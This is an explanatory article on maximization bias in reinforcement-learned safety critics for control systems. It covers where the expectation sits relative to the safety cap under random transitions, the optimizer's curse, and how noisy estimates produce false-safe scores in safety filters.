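# Maximization bias in reinforcement-learned safety critics under random transitions

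## Safety critics and what they learn when transitions are random

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A safety critic is a function learned this way that scores how far a system can stay from failure if it acts as well as possible from now on. A controller for a task such as flying a drone or driving a car can use the critic to check each action beforehand and block dangerous ones. Each training step updates the critic using its own estimates, taking the highest of several estimated action values as a stand-in for the best the system can do next. If those estimates are noisy, the highest is too high on average, an error called maximization bias, and the critic then overstates safety. Measuring the overstatement requires a correct value to compare with, but when chance affects how the system moves, the equation that defines this value has two versions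 that give different results.

### States, margins and the value of a state

A state s is a full description of the system at one moment. For a car on a mountain road, it might be position, heading and speed. An action a is something the controller can do in that state, such as braking. A transition takes the system from s to a next state s'. On dry asphalt, s and a determine s' almost completely. On ice, the same braking from the same state sometimes stops the car and sometimes makes it slide, so s' is random, and the controller usually does not know the probabilities.

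The failure set contains the states the designer wants to rule out, here every position beyond the edge of the road. A safety margin g(s) assigns each state a number, positive if the state is allowed and negative if it is a failure. A natural choice is the distance to the edge, counted as negative beyond it.

A margin describes only the present. A car one metre from the edge at high speed has a margin of 1 but may be certain to go over. The value of a state also accounts for the future. In a system without randomness, each possible course of action has a lowest margin that it ever produces, and the value is the highest of these. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) defines value this way but adds a disturbance, an opponent that pushes the system towards failure. A positive value then means that some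 way of acting keeps the system out of the failure set forever, whatever the disturbance does.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards over time, which suits this problem badly because an hour of safe driving does not make up for one second outside the safe region. The control-theoretic method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which takes a known model of the system and solves a differential equation for the value on a grid covering the whole state space. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), reports practical use of the grid-based method on systems of at most six dimensions, and this limit led researchers to turn to learning.

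In discrete steps and without chance, the value obeys a short equation:

V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s')}

The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation would lead from any initial guess to the answer if the operation were a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a fixed factor. Akametalu and colleagues show with a simple counterexample that it is not. If all margins lie between −L and L, a table of values filled with any single constant below −L satisfies the equation. For example, with margins between −5 and 5, a table that reads −100 everywhere is a solution, although it marks every state as bound to fail. Grid methods avoid this problem by starting from V = g, but starting a neural network from random weights does not prevent it.

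### The discounted equation and the target it gives

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried a discounted version of the problem over to reinforcement learning. Written for a critic Q(s,a), which scores taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards, the discounted safety Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a')}

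The inner maximum is the score of the best action in the next state. Taking the minimum with g(s) keeps the target from exceeding the system's current margin. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, mixes this capped value with the current margin. One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1−γ it stops at the current state, and the current margin is the final score.

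The discount makes the equation learnable. If two guesses of the value at s' differ, capping both at the same number cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution from any starting guess. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. For γ below 1 it is somewhat optimistic, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the 2018 formulation as an approximation of the original reachability problem. Fisac and colleagues checked values from Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning action values from experience, against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

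Q-learning needs no model. It works from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state that followed. From one such record it computes the target

y = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a')}

with the critic's current estimates on the right, and then moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards y.

Suppose the car is one metre from the edge, so g(s) = 1, and it brakes on dry road. In the next state the critic scores accelerating at −2, holding course at 0.2 and steering inwards at 0.6. The maximum, 0.6, is below the cap of 1, so it is unchanged. With γ = 0.9 the target is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the old estimate for braking was 0.90 and the learning rate is one half, the new estimate is 0.77. If the best next score had been 4, the cap would have reduced it to 1 and the target would have been 1, the present margin. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026),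 in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that in their version of the equation the safety value never exceeds g(s) under any policy.

### Where to take the average

Most of this theory assumes that s and a determine s'. The survey by Ganai and colleagues classifies seven model-free methods by the kind of noise they handle, and five of them, Fisac and colleagues' among them, appear as deterministic. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) likewise states its safety recursion under deterministic dynamics. With one possible next state there is nothing to average. With several, the equation needs an average over s', and there are two places to put it. Write B(s') for the best score in the next state, max over a' of Q(s',a'), and E for the average over next states. The average can go outside the cap:

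Q(s,a) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ E[min{g(s), B(s')}]

or inside it:

Q(s,a) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), E[B(s')]}

Now suppose the car is on ice, again one metre from the edge, and brakes. Half the time the tyres grip and it reaches a wide stretch of road where the best score is 4, and half the time it slides and the best score is −3. If the average is taken outside the cap, the cap first cuts 4 to 1, the mean of 1 and −3 is −1, and the result is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the average is taken inside the cap, the mean of 4 and −3 is 0.5, which the cap leaves unchanged, and the result is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The first version therefore scores braking as unsafe and the second scores it as safe, from the same data.

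The disagreement always has this direction because E[min{g, B}] is at most min{g, E[B]}. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since min{g, x} is concave in x. It can also be shown directly. For every next state, min{g, B} is at most g and at most B, so its average is at most g and at most E[B]. The gap between the two capped terms equals the smaller of two quantities, the average amount by which B exceeds g and the average amount by which it falls short. It is zero when B always lies on one side of g. In the icy example, B exceeds 1 by 3 half the time, which averages 1.5, and falls short by 4 half the time, which averages 2. The gap is therefore 1.5, or 1.35 after the discount. It arises because averaging B before applying the cap lets the surplus from gripping the road offset part of the shortfall from sliding.

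The ordering also holds for the converged critics. Applying the inside form's right-hand side to the outside form's solution lowers no entry. Applying it again lowers none either, because raising the scores on the right never lowers the result. The sequence converges to the inside form's solution, which is therefore at least as high as the outside form's for every state and action.

Under a worst-case treatment of uncertainty, the smallest B over all possible next states replaces the average, and applying the cap before or after taking that minimum gives the same number. The classical Hamilton-Jacobi setting has this property because it models uncertainty as an opponent. Ganai and colleagues note that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative, and they call random dynamics the more reasonable setting. Under random dynamics, the critic averages over next states, so the two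 forms can give different values.

### What a single recorded transition can estimate

The target y uses only the next state that occurred. For a fixed critic, the average of y over the possible next states equals the right-hand side of the outside form, because y applies the cap to each outcome separately. On the icy road the two possible targets are 1.0 and −2.6, and their mean is −0.8. Single-sample targets are therefore unbiased for the outside form, and ordinary tabular Q-learning with suitable step sizes converges to that form's solution. The same targets are too low on average for the inside form, by 1.35 in this example.

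Averaging several next states before applying the cap reduces this shortfall without removing it. With two independent draws from the same state and action, the mean target on the icy road is −0.125, between −0.8 and 0.55, and it rises towards 0.55 as the number of draws grows. A robot rarely gets to repeat a transition from exactly the same state, so this method mostly needs a simulator or a learned model. Another method is to keep a separate table W(s,a) that estimates E[B(s')] and apply the cap only when reading the table. A single next state then gives an unbiased target for W, because the samples are averaged before the cap is applied. The inside form can therefore be learned, though not with the usual target.

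Rao and colleagues use the inside form throughout. Their method learns task performance and safety together, with a safety critic that evaluates the current policy against an adversarial disturbance. Both the critic's equation and the discounted value equation in their appendix put the average over next states inside the cap. Their convergence proof for tabular learning assumes that the random estimate of the target is unbiased for this equation. The appendix repeats the assumption and derives the learning dynamics from it, but never constructs such an estimate from a single transition. The appendix does use Jensen's inequality to move an absolute value inside an expectation when proving that the operators are contractions, but not to justify the target.

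How much this matters depends on the implementation. If someone codes the standard target y but cites the inside form, which averages before capping, the theorem does not cover the program. The error is cautious, though, because the learned values are lower than those in the equation. An implementation that averages before capping gets the higher values. The two forms give the same values in the paper's exact computation because it uses a deterministic double integrator, a point that moves along a line under bounded acceleration.

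The inside form also affects the paper's safety guarantee. In the icy example, it gives +0.55 to an action that half the time leads to a state from which the car cannot be saved. Rao and colleagues exclude such cases by separately assuming that, for every action that may leave the set of states where safety is achievable, the critic is strictly negative under at least one disturbance that can cause the exit. They explain that they cannot derive this from the equation because the critic's value depends on states outside that set, about which they have assumed nothing. The outside form would make the condition easier to meet, though it too can give a positive score to an action with a small chance of disaster.

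### Two sign conventions

So far we have used safety margins, so larger values are safer. Much of the literature uses costs instead. Ganai and colleagues use a cost that is zero when there is no violation and positive in the failure set, and the controller minimises the largest cost it will ever encounter. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) takes the value of a state as the lowest action value, where Fisac and colleagues' problem takes the highest. *λ-Reachability* (2026) writes the discounted equation for a fixed policy with a maximum where the margin version has a minimum. The two conventions are related by ℓ(s) = −g(s) and C(s,a) = −Q(s,a), where ℓ is the cost and C is the cost critic. Switching between them turns every maximum into a minimum and vice versa.

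| | Margin convention | Cost convention |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at s | g(s) < 0 | ℓ(s) > 0 |
| Safest action | highest Q | lowest C |
| Target | (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a')} | (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), min over a' of C(s',a')} |
| Error that overstates safety | estimate too high | estimate too low |

When the critic learns costs instead of margins, higher values are less safe, and the cap on the target becomes a floor at the present cost. Averaging after applying the floor now gives a larger value than averaging before it, which is still the less safe estimate. The maximum over noisy margins becomes a minimum over noisy costs, which is too low on average, so the critic is still too optimistic about safety.

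If the cost is never negative, every state from which the system can stay safe has a true value of exactly zero, so the critic does not measure the remaining safety margin. The sign that indicates danger also varies between papers. El-Hajj and colleagues make g negative inside a target that the controller should reach, while Akametalu and colleagues make their function negative inside a target that it should avoid.

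Critics that estimate a probability of failure also rank actions with lower values as better, but they follow a simpler rule. The probability is 1 in a failure state. In any other state, it is the average, over possible next states, of the lowest failure probability available there. This rule has no cap, so the two forms are the same.

### From the critic's sign to an action

The most direct use of a safety critic is a safety filter, a rule that overrides a task controller only when the critic scores its proposed action as unsafe. In the least-restrictive version that Rao and colleagues use as a baseline, the filter executes the proposed action unless its score, Q(s,a), is negative, in which case it substitutes the action with the highest safety score. A second version, the hard mask, discards all actions with negative scores and picks the best remaining one for the task. A third executes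 the action closest to the proposed one among those with non-negative scores.

With an exact critic, these rules work as intended. Rao and colleagues tested them on the double integrator, with 60,379 states and nine accelerations. They verified that in every state where safety was achievable, the actions with non-negative scores were exactly those that preserved it. None of the three rules produced violations, but they gave up different amounts of task performance. The hard mask lost 0.301 on average against the best safe controller, and the least-restrictive filter lost 0.452.

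The filter uses only the sign of the score, so small errors matter only near zero. The dangerous error is a false-safe one, where an action whose true value is negative gets a non-negative score, because the filter then does nothing. On the icy road, this can happen even without estimation noise. The filter lets the car brake if the score is 0.55 but overrides it if the score is −0.8.

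## Why the maximum of noisy estimates comes out too high

Even a perfectly learned critic can score braking on the icy road as safe if its equation averages over the possible next states before applying the cap. In practice, critics also have maximization bias, because their action values are noisy estimates and the training target uses the highest of them.

### The proof

Suppose a state has m actions with true values q₁ to qₘ, and the critic holds an estimate Xᵢ of each. Suppose also that every estimate is unbiased, so that it would equal the true value on average if someone could collect the training data over and over again. Let j be an action with the highest true value. In every data set, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for j. Averaging both sides gives

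E[max over i of Xᵢ] ≥ E[Xⱼ] = qⱼ = max over i of qᵢ

The left side is the average of the critic's maximum, and the right side is the value it should have. Their difference, the maximization bias, equals the average amount by which the top estimate exceeds the estimate for j, so it is zero only if no other estimate is ever higher. Van Hasselt (2013) shows in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the bias is zero if and only if every truly best action has the top estimate with probability one. If two actions tie for best, zero bias would therefore require their estimates to agree in every data set, which independent noise rules out.

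The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the noise or about independence between actions, which affect only the size of the bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with two options of equal true value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the top estimate overstates the value on average. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so there is no bias. In a safety critic, errors therefore create maximization bias when they differ between actions, but not when they raise or lower the scores of all actions in a state together.

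Smith and Winkler describe a decision analysis in which a consultant estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The client should expect that project to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name of this effect to their paper. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options with the same true value and independent Gaussian errors. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the noise with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

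Equal true values are the worst case, because then only noise determines which option has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart. In their *Correction to* the paper (2007), they replace their original results for this case, attributing the mistake to a simulation error. The corrected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations when Δ = 0, 0.54 when Δ is one standard deviation, and 0.21 when it is two. The original paper reported 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two.

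The withdrawn numbers are close to the maximization bias. Disappointment compares the top estimate with the true value of the option it belongs to, while maximization bias compares it with the true value of the best option. Calculating the maximization bias directly for these three options gives 0.22 and 0.05. The disappointment of 0.54 is larger than 0.22 because noise sometimes puts an inferior option on top, and the client then gets less than the best option would have given. Disappointment matters more for a safety filter, because the system takes the action with the top score and gets that action's true value. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) defines overestimation in Q-learning in a similar way, as the amount by which an estimate exceeds what the system would achieve by following its own top scores.

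### The size of the error in Q-learning

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the bias for Q-learning thirteen years before the optimizer's curse had its name. They assumed that all m actions in the next state have the same true value, and that each estimate carries an independent error, uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The average overestimate in the target is then

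γε(m−1)/(m+1)

If the errors are rescaled from [−ε, ε] to [0, 1], the largest of m independent uniform draws averages m/(m+1). Scaling back gives 2ε·m/(m+1) − ε = ε(m−1)/(m+1). The target multiplies the next state's value by the discount γ, so the average overestimate is γε(m−1)/(m+1). With four actions and γ = 0.9, each target is too high by 0.54ε on average.

If the true values differ, this figure is an upper limit. The overestimate falls to zero once the error interval of the best action no longer overlaps with any other. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation tasks to come close to the limit, since many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and expected games to stay near zero, since few moves are good. A safety critic probably faces both situations. When a car has a clear escape route, one or two actions stand out, but once it has begun to slide, steering left, steering right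 and braking may all end in nearly the same way, and noise then determines which has the highest estimate.

### Where random transitions enter

Thrun and Schwartz attributed the errors to the function approximator, the network or other device that stores the values. Random transitions are a separate source of error.

The target for Q(s,a) contains the maximum over a' of Q(s',a'), where s' is the state that actually followed. The maximum can be taken after seeing s' because the controller will also know s' when it chooses its next action. After braking on ice, for example, it will know whether the tyres gripped before it decides how to steer. If Q is exact, the maximum is the best score available in s', and averaging it over the possible next states gives the average that the equation requires, so there is no bias, however random the transitions are.

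Q(s',a') should equal an average over all the states that could follow s' under action a', but the dataset includes only a few of them. Suppose the outcome of a single transition has standard deviation σ and the data contain k transitions for that state and action. An estimate that averages them has standard deviation σ/√k. Each action's estimate is based on different transitions and so has its own error, and the maximum tends to favor actions whose errors are positive. If transitions were deterministic, a tabular critic would have no noise from this source, because one recorded transition would determine Q(s',a') given correct values for later states.

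With a critic that stores state values, V(s), a program may apply the undiscounted equation by drawing one next state for each action and taking the highest V among them. Under random transitions, the result can be too high on average even if V is exact. Suppose there are two actions, and each independently leads to a state worth +0.3 or −0.3 with equal chance. Both actions have a true value of 0. At least one of the two draws is +0.3 three quarters of the time, so the maximum averages 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3 = +0.15. This average is the value for a controller that could see the outcome of each action before choosing.

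Averaging several draws per action before taking the maximum reduces the error to about 0.11 with two draws and 0.08 with four. A Q-table does this averaging as it accumulates data. When each of its entries is based on one recorded transition, it has the same +0.15 bias as a program that always draws one successor per action and maximises over the draws. The table can improve as more transitions come in, but the program repeats the error at every update.

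Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues that overestimation originates in the one-step randomness of the targets, which comes from random transitions, random rewards and changes in the policy during training. Özalp proves an upper bound on the overestimation that grows with the variance of a critic that outputs a distribution of values instead of a single number. The proof compares the average result of maximising over random draws from that distribution with the result of maximising over its means. The two-action example makes the same comparison, where drawing before maximising gives +0.15 and averaging before maximising gives 0. A critic that had learned the means exactly would have no overestimate to correct, even if the transitions varied widely. The bound also applies to a softened maximum, which gives some weight to actions below the top one. It grows without limit as the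 softening goes to zero, so it gives no finite figure for the hard maximum in the safety target.

### Four actions, all slightly unsafe

Suppose the system is in a state that is still allowed but from which it can no longer stay safe. It has four actions, each with a true value of −0.05. The critic's estimates of these values have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as they would if a single outcome had a standard deviation of 0.4 and each estimate averaged 16 recorded transitions. The largest of four such errors averages 0.103, so the maximum estimate averages about +0.053, although the true maximum is −0.05.

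Each estimate is negative with probability 0.691, so all four are negative with probability 0.691⁴, or about 0.23. In the other 77% of cases, at least one action gets a non-negative score, and a safety filter that relies on the critic classifies the state as safe even though no action is safe.

Noise alone would cause some of these errors. With a single action there is no maximum and so no bias, but the estimate is still non-negative 31% of the time. The table shows the average maximum and the probability that the state is scored safe, for different numbers of actions and amounts of data.

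| Actions | 16 transitions per action (noise 0.1) | 64 transitions (noise 0.05) | 256 transitions (noise 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.050, 31% | −0.050, 16% | −0.050, 2% |
| 2 | +0.006, 52% | −0.022, 29% | −0.036, 4% |
| 4 | +0.053, 77% | +0.001, 50% | −0.024, 9% |
| 10 | +0.104, 98% | +0.027, 82% | −0.012, 21% |

These figures leave out the cap in the safety target, which can only lower the maximum. Adding actions raises the bias, though each new action adds less than the one before. Adding data lowers it slowly, since halving the noise, and therefore the bias, takes four times as many transitions. The probability of a false-safe score drops faster once the noise is small compared with 0.05, the distance from the true value to zero. An action worth −0.01 would need 25 times as much data for the same reliability, so the critic stays wrong longest in states just outside the safe set.

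Ordinary reinforcement learning can sometimes tolerate such errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that overestimating all values by the same amount would not change the ranking of actions or make the resulting behaviour worse. A safety filter compares each score with zero, so a uniform error can change its decisions. Adding 0.1 to every score in the four-action state keeps the ranking the same but makes the filter mark all four actions as safe.

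### Roulette

The best-known demonstration is a gambling experiment in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010). The player is always in the same state and chooses among 171 actions. Of these, 170 are one-dollar bets on a number, a colour and so on, after which the player can bet again, and the other ends the game with a reward of zero. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best plan is to leave at once. The correct value of those bets is therefore −$0.053, the expected return from betting once and then leaving.

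Van Hasselt ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95 and updated all 171 actions in every trial. After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n at the nth update, the estimated value of every bet was between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly, the estimates were between $9.58 and $9.64. These ranges are too narrow for a few outliers to explain the result. Every bet loses money on average, but its estimated value was higher than that of leaving, and the overestimate was hundreds of times larger than the expected loss.

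The overestimate grows so large because it feeds back on itself. A lucky early payout gives one bet a high estimate, which becomes the maximum. Since every bet leads back to the same state, 95% of that maximum enters the target of all 170 bets, so the next maximum starts from a higher level. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop, in which overestimated values spread backwards to the states and actions that lead to them.

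Once the values are high, a learning rate of 1/n brings them down extremely slowly. Suppose the noise stopped and all bets shared the same overestimate. Each trial would multiply the overestimate by 1 − 0.05/n, since the target includes 95% of the error and the step size is 1/n. Over 100,000 trials, these factors multiply to about 100,000^(−0.05), or 0.56. More than half of an early error would remain, and halving the remainder would take about a million times as many trials. This agrees with van Hasselt's observation that the values were making little progress.

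The roulette experiment had random payouts but deterministic transitions. Van Hasselt states that random transitions with fixed rewards produce the same pattern. The argument about averages over few successors supports this, but the experiment did not test it. The dollar amounts also do not carry over to a safety critic, whose target cannot exceed the current margin.

### When the bias disappears and when it stays

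Q-learning nonetheless converges to the correct values, as the previous section assumed for the version of the equation that averages after capping. Van Hasselt lists the usual conditions for the reward-based case. There are finitely many states and actions, a table stores a separate value for each state-action pair, and every pair receives infinitely many updates. The step sizes must sum to infinity, and the sum of their squares must be finite.

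The two conditions on the step sizes do different jobs. An infinite sum lets the algorithm travel any distance, so it can eventually forget a bad start. A finite sum of squares makes the noise that each update adds die out. With a step size of 1/n an entry is exactly the average of all its targets so far, and the average of more and more targets varies less and less. The maximization bias must then vanish too, because it cannot exceed

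√( ((m−1)/m) × (sum of the variances of the m estimates) )

a bound that van Hasselt's 2013 paper takes from Aven (1985). For the four-action state it gives 0.17, against an actual bias of 0.10. As the variances go to zero, so does the bound. What remains is an error left over from earlier targets, which the discount shrinks at every pass. Roulette meets all of these conditions. It shows how little a guarantee about the limit can say about the first 100,000 trials.

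Many practical programs use a constant step size, so the noise never dies out. Each entry becomes a weighted average that favors recent targets. If the targets are independent, its variance settles at α/(2−α) times the variance of a single target, where α is the step size. A step size of 0.1 therefore leaves as much noise as averaging 19 targets, however long training lasts. If a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the four-action example, the entry's standard deviation settles at 0.092 and the average maximum at about +0.045.

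A fixed data set has the same effect for a different reason. A robot's log may contain 16 transitions for some state and action. Replaying the log thousands of times with decaying step sizes removes the noise of the updates, and the table converges to the exact solution for a world in which those 16 outcomes are the only possible ones, each as frequent as in the log. That world differs from the real one by chance, and the maximum tends to select actions whose recorded outcomes happened to be good. More computation does not remove this bias because it does not change the recorded outcomes.

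Neural networks add errors that don't come from chance. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this with ten actions that all had the same true value in any given state. They fitted a polynomial to each action's noise-free true values at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The ten curves still differed between the sampled points, and their maximum was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sampled point, gave larger overestimates because it was less accurate between those points.

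Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that does not require independent errors. Suppose all m actions in a state have the same true value, and their errors sum to zero with mean squared error C > 0. The maximum is then too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). In the four-action state with C = 0.01, this is 0.058, more than the 0.05 gap between the true value and zero, so the critic scores the state as safe whenever the errors meet these conditions. The bound shrinks as m grows, but they explain that this reflects the particular errors needed to attain it. In their simulations with independent errors, the bias grew with the number of actions.

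In the same paper, van Hasselt and colleagues examined deep Q-networks (DQN), which combine Q-learning with a neural network, on deterministic Atari video games. They compared the network's value estimates with the returns that the best learned policy achieved. On the six games they show, the estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly so, and in the games with the most extreme overestimates the scores dropped when the overestimation began. Thrun and Schwartz had seen something similar in a small simulated robot task where no state could be worth more than 1. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more. They explained this with one of their theorems, which limits how large the approximation error may be before Q-learning is expected to fail. They add that an approximator with limited memory is often likely to keep some minimum error,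 whereas the error of methods that store every example may approach zero as the data grow. In a safety critic that uses a neural network, random transitions therefore add to an approximation error that would exist without them.

### No estimator is right on average

Van Hasselt (2013) explains that, for most problems of interest, no formula can estimate the largest true value without bias. The paper credits the result for two normal distributions to Blumenthal and Cohen (1968), and its extension to any number of variables and a wider class of distributions to Dhariyal and colleagues (1985).

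A simple version of the proof uses random transitions with two outcomes. Suppose action A leads to a state worth +1 with unknown probability p and otherwise to a state worth −1, and action B does the same with probability r. The larger true value is 2 max(p,r) − 1. The data are n recorded transitions for each action, and the probability of any particular set of records is a product of factors p, 1−p, r and 1−r. An estimator assigns a number to each possible set of records. Its average is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its records, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in p and r.

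When r is 0.5 and p rises from 0 to 1, the larger true value stays at 0 until p reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1. A polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so no polynomial can match this, and no estimator can have the right average for every p. The argument for Gaussian noise is similar, because the average of any estimator changes smoothly with the true values, while the maximum has a kink where the best action changes.

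The result rules out an estimator that is correct on average for all possible true values. An estimator can still be correct for some of them, or err on the low side for all of them, as a critic would if it gave every action the lowest possible margin. A lower bound on safety is therefore still possible, but any correction that removes the overestimate in every state introduces an underestimate in some.

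As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value that the analyst holds before seeing the data. This moves an unusually high estimate back towards what was plausible beforehand. If the prior is correct, the estimate for the chosen option is right on average. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the average is over all the problems the prior describes, not over repeated data for one fixed problem. Ben-Haim raises the practical objection that someone has to supply these distributions.

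Correcting the estimates with a prior centred on 0 does not change a safety filter's decisions, because shrinking an estimate toward 0 does not change its sign. Suppose the prior for every action is centred on 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise. The corrected estimate is then half the original. In the four-action state, the average maximum falls from +0.053 to +0.026, but at least one action still appears safe 77% of the time. A prior centred on −0.1 would lower this to 24%, but that improvement comes entirely from assuming in advance that actions in such a state are probably unsafe.

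## How the minimum in the safety target limits and passes on the error

In ordinary Q-learning, the target is the reward plus γ times the highest estimated score in the next state. Adding the reward doesn't change an error in that score, so if the highest score is 0.1 too high on average, the target is 0.1γ too high. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) describes how such an overestimate spreads through the Bellman equation. A safety target first caps the next score at the present margin g. The cap can remove all, part or none of the overestimate, depending on how the next state compares with the present one.

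### Three cases

Let m be the true best score in the next state and M the critic's noisy estimate of it. The maximization bias is then b = E[M] − m. Before discounting, the error in the target is E[min{g, M}] − min{g, m}. The claims below are derived from this formula, not from experiments.

If m is at or above g, the correct capped score is g. Since min{g, M} never exceeds g, an upward error in M has no effect. The average error is therefore zero or negative, and its size is the average amount by which M falls short of g. A car at the narrowest point of a road that widens ahead is in this situation.

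If m is below g, the correct capped score is m, and the error is b minus the average amount by which M exceeds g. When the gap between m and g is much larger than the noise, M almost never reaches g, so nearly all of the bias remains in the capped score. When m is just below g, the cap removes part of the bias, and the error cannot exceed g − m.

The four-action state from the previous section, where every action is worth −0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, shows both effects. Suppose the system is about to enter that state. The last row of the table replaces it with a state whose four actions are each worth 0.2.

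| Present margin g | True best next score m | Average of M | Average of min{g, M} | Error before discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.053 | +0.053 | +0.103 |
| 0.02 | −0.05 | +0.053 | +0.006 | +0.056 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | +0.303 | +0.020 | 0.000 |

With a margin of 0.5, the cap has no effect. With a margin of 0.02, it takes effect in about two thirds of data sets but still passes on more than half of the bias. The error vanishes only in the last row, where the future is better than the present.

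The error therefore passes most freely in states where the current margin still looks fine but danger lies ahead. A safety filter has to act in these states, because once the margin has shrunk to almost nothing, it is often too late to steer away.

### The cap does not change the sign

If g is positive, min{g, M} is negative exactly when M is negative. The cap lowers large positive scores but never makes them negative, so it does not protect a filter that uses only the sign. In the first two rows of the table, M, and therefore the capped score, is non-negative in 77% of data sets, whether the margin is 0.5 or 0.02. An error of 0.05 is enough to make a true score of −0.05 non-negative, and the cap allows errors up to g + 0.05.

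The target's other term, (1−γ)g, makes this slightly worse because it is positive whenever the present state is allowed. With γ = 0.99 and g = 0.5, it raises the chance of a non-negative target from 77% to 79%. With γ = 0.9, the target would be +0.005 even if the critic's estimate of the next score, −0.05, were exactly right, so a low discount factor can produce a false-safe score without any noise.

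In a failure state, g is negative and the minimum keeps the target at or below g, so overestimating the next state's value cannot make the target positive. False-safe targets therefore occur only in allowed states. A neural network's output can differ from its targets, though, so the critic may still give a failure state a positive score.

When transitions are random, the usual single-transition target removes the bias in some outcomes but not in others. In the icy-road example, the present margin is 1, and the best next score is 4 if the tyres grip and −3 if the car slides, each half the time. If the critic overestimates both next scores by 0.1, the cap removes the error after a grip but lets it through in full after a slide. With γ = 0.9, braking is scored at −0.755 instead of −0.8, an overestimate of 0.045 that comes entirely from the slide. If the program averages the next scores before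 applying the cap, the average of 0.6 stays below 1, so the errors from both outcomes pass through and the overestimate is 0.09.

### Noise under the cap also pushes downwards

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives maximization bias from Jensen's inequality, since the maximum is a convex function of the scores. The minimum that caps the safety target is concave, which reverses the inequality. Noise therefore pushes the target up when the maximum is taken and down when the cap is applied.

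Capping the average estimate first, and then accounting for the variation in the estimates, separates the two effects. In the second row of the table, the average of M is 0.053, which the cap reduces to 0.02. This is 0.070 above the true score, which is the upward effect. But the cap lowers individual values of M above 0.02 without raising those below it, so the average after capping is 0.006. This downward effect of 0.014 leaves an error of 0.056.

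The upward and downward effects need not cancel, and either can be larger. In this four-action state with noise of 0.1, they would cancel only if the present margin exceeded the true next score by about 0.002. The target is too high on average at any larger margin and slightly too low at any smaller one. With fewer actions and more noise, the downward effect is stronger. For example, suppose there are two actions, each worth −0.05, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and g again 0.02. The upward effect is still 0.07, because the cap limits it, but the downward effect is now 0.078. The capped score therefore averages −0.058, below the true value of −0.05.

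This critic is pessimistic on average, but it still scores the next state as safe in 71% of data sets. The capped score is usually a small positive number, at most 0.02, and occasionally a large negative one. If the system can move to many next states, each with its own data, the negative average helps because these errors partly average out in the score of the action that leads there. It doesn't help if the system usually moves to the same next state. An average error of zero or below is therefore no evidence that a safety critic gets the sign right.

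### A corridor that leads to a hazard

After a single update introduces an error, Q-learning uses the updated score in the targets of earlier states, where another maximum adds to the error. *Faithful Decoding* (2026) shows this build-up in a calculation of equilibrium prices. Its equation has no cap, but it also takes a maximum over uncertain next values. When the program took that maximum over single random draws, the one-step bias appeared to accumulate, and the solution ended up systematically above the correct one.

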